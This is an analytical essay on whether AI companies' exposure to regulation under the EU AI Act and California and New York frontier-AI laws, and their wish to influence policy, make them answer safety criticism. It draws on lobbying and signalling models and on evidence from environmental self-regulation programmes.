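# Regulatory exposure and policy ambitions as drivers of AI lab responsiveness

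## What the claim says and what three governments can demand

On 10 July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary Code of Practice written by independent experts, and the companies that build the most capable AI models had to decide that summer whether to sign it. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, did not sign.

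AI companies respond differently when researchers, journalists or campaigners criticize their safety work. Some publish the missing report or change the practice, and others change nothing. One political explanation is that a company is more likely to change its safety practices in response if officials can hurt it, or if it wants something from them, because looking careless then does it more harm.

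### Two causes in one claim

That sentence joins two causes. Regulatory exposure is what a company stands to lose if officials fine, restrict, delay or investigate it. Policy ambition is a company's wish to strengthen, weaken or redirect laws and official decisions. Both give a company a reason to care about its safety credibility, meaning how far officials believe what it tells them about the risks of its models and how it handles them.

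A company can be exposed to regulation without having policy ambitions, or have the ambitions without the exposure. For example, a developer might sell a chatbot to Europeans from abroad but employ no lobbyists in Brussels and have no view on what the law should be. A research start-up, on the other hand, might have nothing on the European market and very little revenue, but have founders who want Congress to license AI developers. Hardly any official could fine the start-up, but its founders badly want to be heard. If fear of penalties drives responsiveness, the chatbot seller should answer its critics, mostly on points that a regulator could punish. If the wish for influence drives it, the start-up should answer its critics, most readily while legislators are paying attention. The largest developers tend to have both motives, so in practice it is hard to tell which one is behind their responses.

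A company with policy ambitions may seek officials' trust to get rules that suit it and burden its rivals. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulated industry has bent regulation to its own interest and against the public's. So even strong evidence that ambitious companies answer their critics would not show whether the public gains from their ambition.

### What counts as a response

Responsiveness means that a company changes its safety practices or disclosures because of outside criticism or an outside request. The easiest response is a changed statement, such as new wording on a website or a spokesperson's promise to look into the matter. Publishing a document takes more work. The document might be a set of test results or a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The most demanding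 response is a change of practice that takes money or time or limits the company's freedom of action, such as postponing a release, withdrawing a model, or giving outside testers access and letting them publish what they find.

Only a change of practice that puts the company at a disadvantage is strong evidence. A company can issue a statement whether or not it means to change anything. A document is somewhat better evidence because outsiders can hold later conduct against it, but a company can fill it with things it was already doing. An indifferent company would be unlikely to postpone a launch while its rivals go ahead. Yet a delay shows only that the company was serious, not why it acted, and the reasons may be purely technical. The "because" in the definition needs separate evidence from dates, the company's internal reasoning, or a comparison with another company that met the same criticism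 with less at stake politically.

Regulators have the same difficulty with company statements. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which the signatories argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for instance, computing power and test results.

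Signing the Code of Practice falls somewhere between publishing a document and changing a practice, and its cost is uncertain. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way. Signing may even save money for a company that already does most of what the Code sets out. A signature is therefore weak evidence of responsiveness until someone checks what the company changed to honour it.

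Legislation complicates the grading further. Once a law requires a company to publish a safety framework, publishing one is compliance, and a critic who had asked for it can claim little credit. The grading therefore depends heavily on when each law took effect.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has applied a separate set of rules to general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires every provider to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

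The Act places heavier duties on providers of models that carry "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to providers of open-source models.

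The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Its AI Office, which enforces them, also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That first year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Article 101* text caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. It must consider commitments under the Code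 when setting the amount, which presumably helps companies that kept them.

Providers may face something worse than a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* text allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned this power in public on 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

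A company's exposure depends on the odds of enforcement as well as the size of the penalty, and the odds are harder to estimate. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more. Soares also reports that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. A company might reasonably conclude from this pressure that the Commission will hesitate to enforce the AI Act.

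The Office has nonetheless begun to use its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. He adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. By November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on safety incidents, including how each had changed its security and safety practices since. Requests for information are much weaker than a recall, but a company that gives misleading answers already risks a fine.

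Companies can face regulatory exposure under other EU laws too. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images appeared there. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) identifies X's Grok tool as the subject of the inquiry.

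The AI Act imposes the same duties on Meta and Google, with the same 3% ceiling on fines, whether or not they sign. The fines alone therefore cannot explain why Google signed and Meta refused. If exposure is the reason, the two companies must have judged the odds of being fined differently or had different things at stake elsewhere.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), calls it the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from developers of frontier models. The statute defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The main burden falls on "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

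The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

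The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU can fine up to 3%. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, but they are unlikely to make the largest developers rebuild their safety work on their own.

SB 53's larger effect may be to hold developers to what they say publicly. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer is also liable if it breaks its own published framework. Statements and documents, the easy responses, have therefore been somewhat riskier since January 2026, because a large developer that promises and does not deliver risks a lawsuit. It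 can still get out of a commitment by rewriting the framework, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The statute also protects whistleblowers. Developers may not retaliate when employees who work on critical safety risks report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or a responsible superior. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

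New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is close to the Californian model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, from 1 January 2027 developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and describes a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and a later one up to $3 million. The amendments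 also added California's $500 million revenue threshold.

### Washington

Congress could override both state laws through federal preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same matter. SB 53 itself gives way wherever that happens. Congress has not yet passed a general AI safety statute, though *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counts dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. One Senate draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A draft like that gives a company reason to want influence whether it supports or opposes the bill.

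The executive branch has acted without waiting for a statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that calls for a "voluntary framework" for government review of frontier models. The order does not create a compulsory licence, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that it could not lawfully have done so without statutory authority. But PYMNTS reports that in the same month the White House used export controls to block Anthropic's newest models and pressed OpenAI to restrict the release of a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and notes that the administration reportedly finished it in August without making it public.

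A company can look up the maximum fine under EU rules and the steps that lead to it. The US government instead makes decisions about individual models, under rules the company may not be able to read, and good relations with officials may be its best protection. Fear of penalties and the desire for influence then lead to similar behavior, so American evidence will separate the two causes less cleanly than European evidence.

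### Rival explanations

Pressures other than politics could also make a company answer its critics. Business customers may refuse to buy from a supplier that looks reckless, and investors may worry about lawsuits. In either case, a company would respond even where no official was watching. Staff may threaten to leave or go public, and SB 53 now protects some of those who speak up. Past scandals may matter too, though a company could learn from them either to settle criticism early or that outrage passes. A founder who holds the deciding votes can ignore investors, staff and critics, or give way to them out of personal conviction. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and in 2025 Musk controlled xAI, so founder control appears to fit the pattern of signatures about as well as politics does.

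## Why fear of regulation or hope of influence could make a company answer criticism

Economists and political scientists have described four reasons a company facing regulation or seeking influence might answer its critics, though mostly with polluters and lobbyists in mind. It might hope for lighter enforcement, try to head off a stricter law, protect the value of its advice to officials, or keep officials willing to be seen with it. We need to understand these reasons before we can test the political explanation against rivals such as founder control.

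### Lighter enforcement

A regulator with few inspectors has to guess which companies are worth inspecting. A company that fixes a fault when a researcher points it out looks less worth inspecting than one that ignores the researcher, so it saves the cost of inspections and runs a smaller risk of a fine. Innes and Sam (2008) list this among possible reasons companies cut pollution voluntarily, alongside avoiding lawsuits and boycotts.

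Cooperating to win better treatment from a regulator only works if the regulator notices the cooperation and is free to reward it. EU regulators have some of that freedom, since they take commitments under the Code of Practice into account when setting fines. The AI Office watches a small number of developers and can question all of them, whereas an environmental agency watches thousands of plants. An AI company is therefore unlikely to escape notice by cooperating, and can more realistically hope for a smaller fine or friendlier follow-up questions.

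### Heading off a stricter law

A company can also fear a law that does not exist yet. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compare a campaign for regulation to a rival's entry into a market. Consumers who want a law have to pay to organise, inform themselves and lobby. An established firm usually keeps rivals out by making entry less profitable. A company facing a campaign instead gives its opponents part of what they want, restraining itself just enough that the remaining gain from a law no longer covers the cost of campaigning for one.

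A hypothetical example shows why the restraint stays moderate. Suppose a strict safety law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 60, so the public campaigns. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 45, the law would add only 55, less than the cost of the campaign. Companies have no reason to offer much more than 40, the point at which the campaign stops being worth its cost. Maxwell and colleagues show that under some conditions everyone gains from this, because nobody spends money on a political fight. They also report that American firms released less toxic waste where the threat of regulation was greater.

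A developer that restrains itself to head off a law, however, bears the whole burden of that restraint, while the whole industry benefits, including companies that did nothing. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave the restraint to others. The hope of avoiding a law should thus lead companies to make joint pledges more readily than it leads any one of them to answer a critic.

Voluntary agreements can also signal that there is no serious threat of regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models the case in which a government offers companies publicity and modest help because political opposition has made a tax impossible. Companies that accept the offer are agreeing to a weak substitute for a law that was never going to pass, rather than acting to prevent one.

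### Protecting the value of advice

Officials who write AI rules depend on developers for much of what they know. A developer knows far more than a legislator about how dangerous its next model is, and it would usually like the answer to sound reassuring. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can credibly convey when the listener knows that their interests differ. The adviser ends up giving a coarse answer. It divides the possible facts into bands and reports only the band that contains the truth. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the listener can learn. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

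Suppose risk runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the risk, the developer wants them 0.1 laxer, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The developer can credibly give only two answers, "high" for risks above 0.7 and "low" for the rest. The legislator responds with a strictness of 0.85 or 0.35, the middle of each band. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the developer would like a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting the risk. If the developer wanted rules only 0.02 laxer, it could credibly distinguish five bands. If it wanted them 0.25 laxer or more, the legislator would learn nothing from its answer.

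All this concerns a single conversation, whereas *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers repeated advice. The listener is unsure of the adviser's motives and can judge them only by what the adviser does. An adviser who is repeatedly accurate becomes credible, and that credibility is worth protecting. But Sobel also describes situations in which the adviser gains by using a good reputation to deceive the listener. A company might be scrupulous on small matters for years and then mislead officials on the bill that matters most.

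Ellis and Groll (2018), in *Who Lobbies Whom?*, turn the choice between honesty and lying into an inequality. Their interest group always wants the same policy, while the official wants whichever policy suits the facts. If they meet only once, the official learns nothing from the group. If they meet repeatedly, the official can refuse to see a group again after a lie. The group must then pay a commercial lobbyist to speak for it. It tells the truth, even when the truth hurts its case, if

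F ≥ 2(1 − δ) / (δ × a)

F is the commercial lobbyist's fee, as a fraction of what the group gains when it gets its policy. δ is the weight the group puts on the future. It lies between 0 and 1 and falls if the official may soon leave office. The last term, a, is the chance in any later period that the issue will be important enough to get the official's attention.

With a fee of 0.4 and a δ of 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.28 if the issue comes up in 80% of periods, and honesty is the better strategy. If the issue comes up in only 20% of periods, the figure rises to 1.11 and lying is better. Lying is also better if the issue comes up 80% of the time but δ drops to 0.7, which gives 1.07. An AI company should therefore be most careful to tell the truth when AI policy comes up constantly and the officials in charge look likely to stay. *Commercial Lobbying*, a working paper from Queen's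 University in Canada, applies the same logic to companies that seldom deal with officials. They lose less by misreporting, so officials have less reason to trust them.

Hiring a commercial lobbyist also limits the damage a company suffers from a lie. Ellis and Groll quote an older observation that a lobbyist "can deceive a legislator, but only once", but in their model the official bans only the person who lied and will still listen to someone else on the same issue. A company that has ruined its reputation can therefore hire another lobbyist. Bernhagen and Bräuninger, whose model of corporate lobbying is similar, also find that the power of business depends partly on how the potential harm to its reputation compares with what it spends on lobbying. The richest developers can easily afford a lobbyist's fee.

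Ellis and Groll's model is also hard to apply to AI because they assume that the official always finds out afterwards whether the advice was true. In an earlier model by Austen-Smith and Wright, which Rasmusen (1993) summarises, the legislator can choose to check a claim, and a lobbyist caught lying faces a fixed penalty. Nobody can check in this way whether an AI model had a 1% or a 5% chance of contributing to a disaster that did not happen. Officials can check smaller things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, and outside critics often do this for them. If a researcher shows that a company skipped a promised test, officials may doubt what it tells them about the cost of a bill. The company can limit the damage by running the test.

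These models include an adviser and a listener but no outside critic, so it is an extra assumption that officials judge how honest a company is with them by how it treats researchers. This seems plausible, but it needs evidence.

### Keeping officials willing to be seen with the company

Officials may avoid a company in disrepute even if they believe what it says. McDonnell and Werner (2015), in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, use the term "associative risk" for the chance that a politician will be harmed merely by a connection with such a company. They assume that politicians want to win re-election and dislike risk. After a boycott or protest, such a politician may see the company as a liability and return its campaign donations. The company, expecting this, may donate less in the first place. McDonnell and Werner find both effects in data on boycotted American firms.

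They expect the risk to be greater when a boycott gets more press coverage. They also suggest that the company's response can reduce the risk, which gives a company with political plans a reason to settle with its critics quickly. But the politician only needs the story to go away, and an apology or a new policy document may achieve that as well as a real change in testing.

Companies also have private access to policymakers, which a scandal may hardly affect. According to the headline of Brooks's *Q&A* with Werner, boycotts make politicians back away from a business "at least publicly". A company whose influence depends on technical meetings with civil servants has less to fear from bad publicity than one that wants a senator to sponsor its bill.

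### One inequality and two invented firms

All four motives fit into a single comparison. A company makes the change that a critic asks for if

(Δp × L) + (Δq × V) > C

L is the penalty that officials could impose, and Δp is how much the change lowers the chance of it. V is what the company would gain from the policy outcome it wants, including avoiding any stricter law it opposes, and Δq is how much the change raises the chance of that outcome. C is the cost of the change. The product of L and Δp measures regulatory exposure, and the product of V and Δq measures policy ambition.

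The AI Act's ceiling on fines gives a real value for the largest possible L. Every other number in this example is invented. A large firm with a turnover of €100 billion faces a maximum fine of €3 billion, or 3% of turnover. A small firm with a turnover of €200 million falls under the flat cap of €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover and so a heavier threat relative to its size.

Suppose a critic finds that each firm is neglecting a testing duty under the Act. Fixing the breach would cost the large firm €100 million, mostly through a delayed release, and the small firm €1 million. If the AI Office detects the breach, there is a 50% chance that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. Fixing the breach eliminates that risk. Neither firm wants anything from officials, so V is zero.

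| Chance of detection | Large firm: expected fine avoided | Large firm, cost €100m | Small firm: expected fine avoided | Small firm, cost €1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €300m | Responds | €1.5m | Responds |
| 10% | €150m | Responds | €0.75m | Does not respond |
| 5% | €75m | Does not respond | €0.375m | Does not respond |

The small firm stops responding when the chance of detection falls below about 13%, and the large firm stops below about 7%. The law and the maximum fine are the same in every row. A critic may change the outcome more by publishing the evidence than by complaining privately, because publication raises the chance of detection.

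The large firm might also want a federal law that would save it €1 billion. If it expects that answering the critic would raise the law's chances by three percentage points, answering is worth another €30 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the total comes to €105 million, which is now enough for the firm to respond. A small change in the odds of a valuable law can therefore lead a firm to respond when the threat of a fine alone would not. For the small firm, the same three points on a law worth €10 million would add only €0.3 million, which is not enough to justify a response. Its founders might still respond if they cared about the law for reasons other than money.

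Fear of penalties and hope of influence are easiest to tell apart when a critic asks for something that no law requires. Officials cannot fine a company for declining, so it has little or no reason to fear a penalty, and the only motives left are the hope of influence or the wish to head off a future law. Steps beyond the law are therefore better evidence of policy ambition than compliance is.

The example leaves out that the Commission may well fine less than the maximum, which weakens the motive to respond, and that it can recall a model, which strengthens the motive. It also leaves out that responding can increase a company's exposure, because the authorities can use what the company publishes against it, as under SB 53. For some companies Δp is therefore negative, and their lawyers will advise silence.

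### What models of AI developers add

The inequality describes a single company, but AI developers race each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between pairs of developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that skipped precautions has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns the most.

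If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the results fall into three ranges:

- When the risk of disaster is below about 33%, the developers as a group earn more by skipping precautions, and they skip them.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would earn more as a group by being careful, but each is drawn to cut corners.
- Above about 78%, they are careful without any outside pressure.

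Punishing all risky conduct helps when the danger is in the middle range, but when the danger is low, it can suppress risk-taking that benefits the group. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise each other to be careful. If a developer promises and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. Developers that make no promise are not punished. Careful conduct becomes more common in the middle range, and developers remain free to take risks when the danger is low. However, if punishment hurts the punisher about as much as the cheat, some developers keep making promises and breaking them.

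For a company weighing a voluntary code, this makes the sanction for breaking the code more important than the act of signing it. A pledge that nobody enforces attracts companies that want the credit without the burden of complying. The model also makes risk-taking look better than it is, because a disaster in it destroys only the careless developer's winnings and harms nobody else. Developers in the model can also escape all sanctions by promising nothing, which the AI Act does not allow.

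Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulator altogether. Developers choose whether to make a safe product at extra cost, and users choose whether to adopt it. Users can pay for reports from a good news outlet, which judges a developer correctly with probability q, or follow a bad outlet that guesses. If all users followed the good outlet, their payoffs imply that safety would pay for a developer whenever

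(2q − 1) × b > c

where b is what the developer earns from an adopted product and c is the extra cost of safety. With b at 0.4 and reports that are right 90% of the time, the developer will spend up to 0.32 on safety. With reports that are right 60% of the time it will spend only 0.08, and with coin-flip reports nothing.

In the simulations, where not everyone follows the good outlet, safe development broke down at a cost of about 0.25. It also broke down if good reporting was too expensive or too unreliable. Even under favourable conditions, 38.6% of the starting points led to a population in which all developers were unsafe and no users adopted their products. From the other starting points, the population cycled: good reporting made products safer, users stopped paying for reports because everything seemed safe, and unsafe developers returned to exploit them.

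The model complicates the political explanation because its companies respond to criticism even when no officials are involved. A company that answers a damaging news story may just be afraid of losing customers. Attributing its response to politics would require evidence that it responds more when officials are watching, or on issues that matter to officials but not to customers.

Regulation can also weaken a company's motive to be careful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a case in which one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. Both spend money on safety, and they share the revenue. In the simplest case, with equal costs and an equal split, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without regulation, and each company contributes half of it. If the law requires only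 the second company to bring the product to 0.49, the first can stop spending on safety, because its partner has to make up the difference. The first company's profit then rises from 0.19 to 0.245, its partner's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the law. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split in which both companies receive some revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

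The result depends on who bears the legal duty. If the law had required 0.5 from the first company and a finished level of 1 from the second, safety would have doubled and both companies would have earned more, about 0.25 each. Each company wants the other to invest more but cannot trust its promise to do so, and the law makes that promise binding. A developer may therefore call for regulation out of self-interest, without wanting to appear responsible or planning to burden its rivals. Heavy regulation of a market also does not expose every company in it. If the legal duties fall on a developer's customers, the developer may have less reason to answer critics.

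### Influence without credibility, and credibility without safety

A company may not need officials' trust to influence policy, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. The company or its owners can instead spend money on elections to help put people in office who already agree with them. In Ellis and Groll's model, an official who would choose the same policy whatever the facts receives no lobbying, because information cannot change the decision. In terms of the inequality, V may be enormous for a company with allies in office, but Δq is close to zero, so the company has hardly any reason to please its critics.

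The effect of payments to officials is less clear-cut. In Ellis and Groll's model, groups with minor issues can pay for attention that those issues would not otherwise get. Being able to pay makes the groups more truthful, because they expect to come back and so have more to lose from a lie. This result depends on officials wanting to know the facts and punishing lies even from donors. If officials didn't punish donors' lies, groups could pay to have their lies excused as well as to gain access.

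A company that does need trust may find that looking safe costs less than being safe. Δq depends on what officials believe, and they see only part of what a company does. If publishing a €5 million report would impress them as much as a €100 million testing programme, a company that cared only about influence would publish the report. *Paradox of Credibility* (Jung, 2008) describes conditions under which an adviser's concern for its credibility can even make its messages less truthful. The adviser gets the outcome it wants and keeps its reputation, while the listener ends up worse off. A company may therefore mislead officials even when it has a strong interest in being believed.

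Better checking would make it harder for a company to look safe without being safe, because officials or outside testers could tell a real programme from a well-written report. If companies respond to criticism for political reasons, we would expect them to make serious changes of practice mainly where someone can verify them, and to produce mostly paperwork elsewhere.

### Four predictions

1. **Regulatory exposure predicts compliance with binding demands.** Companies that stand to lose more should be quicker to do what officials can legally require, and should do it more fully where detection is likely. Exposure alone gives them little reason to go further. If heavily exposed companies ignore binding demands as often as others do, the penalties are too small or too unlikely to matter.

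2. **Policy ambition predicts steps beyond the law.** Companies that want to shape the rules, and need officials' trust to do so, should accept more requests that no law backs, especially while a bill they care about is under discussion. It would count against this prediction if companies with little interest in policy volunteered just as much, or if ambitious companies relied on election spending and ignored their critics.

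3. **Responses cluster in visible, cheap measures.** New documents, pledges and appointments should be much more common than delayed releases or withdrawn models. Expensive changes that officials never hear about would point to another motive, such as the convictions of staff or founders.

4. **Responses track what the officials in power want.** A company that responds in order to keep its influence should change its priorities when the government changes. If new officials care more about speed or national security than about catastrophic risk, safety commitments aimed at their predecessors should weaken or acquire new names. A company that keeps the same costly commitments under officials who dislike them is probably acting on something other than political calculation.

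## Evidence from other industries

Researchers have compared hundreds of firms, many of them polluters, that faced inspectors, boycotts and the threat of new laws. These studies provide evidence on the first three predictions but very little on the fourth. The evidence that regulatory exposure changes what companies do is stronger than the evidence that policy ambition does.

### Volunteering to keep inspectors away

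In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels, by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The programme, called 33/50, carried no penalties, and a firm could join by filing a plan. The agency eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 accepted.

To find out why, Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, compared manufacturing firms that joined with those that did not, 325 in all. They also tracked 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. Firms that inspectors had visited more often in 1989 and 1990 were more likely to join. A recent enforcement action, from a violation notice to criminal charges, raised the probability of joining by about 12 percentage points, and about half the firms in the sample joined. Firms that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to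 join, so the hope of winning environmentally minded customers does not seem to have mattered much.

The EPA said that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement. Innes and Sam nonetheless estimate that by 1995 joining had cut a plant's chance of an inspection in a given year by 26%, and its chance of an enforcement action by 44%. The unadjusted yearly rates point the same way:

| Plants with at least one | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
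|---|---|---|
| Inspection, firm joined | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Inspection, firm did not join | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action, firm joined | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Enforcement action, firm did not join | 6.1% | 10.6% |

If the participants' inspection rate had risen as much as everyone else's, it would have reached about 35%. The actual rate was 14% below that. Innes and Sam's adjusted estimates of the reduction average about 17% for the same four years, so the result does not depend heavily on their statistical model. The 26% figure is for 1995 alone, when the effect was largest. The effect on enforcement actions is less steady and is statistically significant only in 1992 and 1995. The average number of inspections per plant also rose equally in both groups. Innes and Sam attribute this to the participants' larger size, since inspectors were paying more attention to large firms by then.

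The main weakness is that firms chose whether to join, and those that volunteered might have had an easier time with inspectors anyway. Innes and Sam test for this and find no sign of it, but such tests work only if the researchers have modelled the firms' choice correctly. Economists also disagree about whether the programme reduced pollution. Innes and Sam estimate that it produced cuts of over 45% of participants' 1990 emissions. Khanna and Damon had estimated less than 19%, and Vidovic and Khanna found that the effect disappeared once they accounted for changes over time that affected all firms.

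This evidence supports half of the first prediction. The more exposed firms did respond more, but to a request that no law backed, whereas the prediction was that exposure alone gives companies little reason to go beyond the law. An inspector who can choose which plants to visit can reward general good behaviour as well as compliance. Voluntary steps by an exposed AI company are therefore weaker evidence of policy ambition than the second prediction assumes, because the company may just want a friendlier regulator.

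Innes and Sam also find some evidence that firms wanted to prevent stricter laws. Firms were more likely to join, and cut their emissions more, if their plants were in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation. Campaigners in those states had a better chance of getting a tougher law. But residents may also have put pressure on polluters in other ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of the fear of legislation.

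Companies that promise to regulate themselves do not always follow through. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act that had promised to police their own compliance. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep it.

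Short and Toffel's results support the first prediction's claim about detection, that companies do more of what they promised when someone is likely to notice. But regulators do not choose at random which plants to watch, so surveillance may not explain the whole difference. The finding about threats weakens the case for frightening AI companies into making commitments. A pledge made at the height of a political scare may be among the least reliable, so outsiders have the most reason to check it.

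### Pledges that nobody enforces

Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, a decade in which an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the conduct of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's trade association adopted a code of conduct, Responsible Care, which every member had to accept.

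The code listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. It required firms to keep reducing waste, for example, but a firm could comply by using less office paper. Firms graded their own progress, and for at least the first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. King and Lenox used ten years of reports from the EPA's register of toxic releases, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the comparisons they improved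 more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm or plant. The study therefore provides no evidence that Responsible Care helped its members overtake other firms, and no firm evidence that it held them back.

King and Lenox think the code attracted firms with poor performance to hide. Large firms, well-known firms, and firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Membership let a poor performer look much like a good one, and after an accident it could cite the code as proof that it had followed accepted practice. Some developers in Han and colleagues' model likewise make promises and break them.

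The study has limits that matter for AI. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox also measured only toxic releases, while the code covered accidents, worker safety and transport too. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, and after 1990 the non-members began to improve faster while the members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing companies that signed a code with those that did not could miss much of what the code achieved.

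Responsible Care fits, though imperfectly, the third prediction, that companies mostly respond with cheap and visible measures. Membership was visible, and the management practices could be cheap. But a firm had to accept the code to stay in its trade association, and many members were probably not responding to any particular critic.

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry eventually tightened the programme, replacing the original codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme that outsiders verify. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. Outside criticism may therefore have changed chemical companies' behaviour even though their collective pledge apparently did not.

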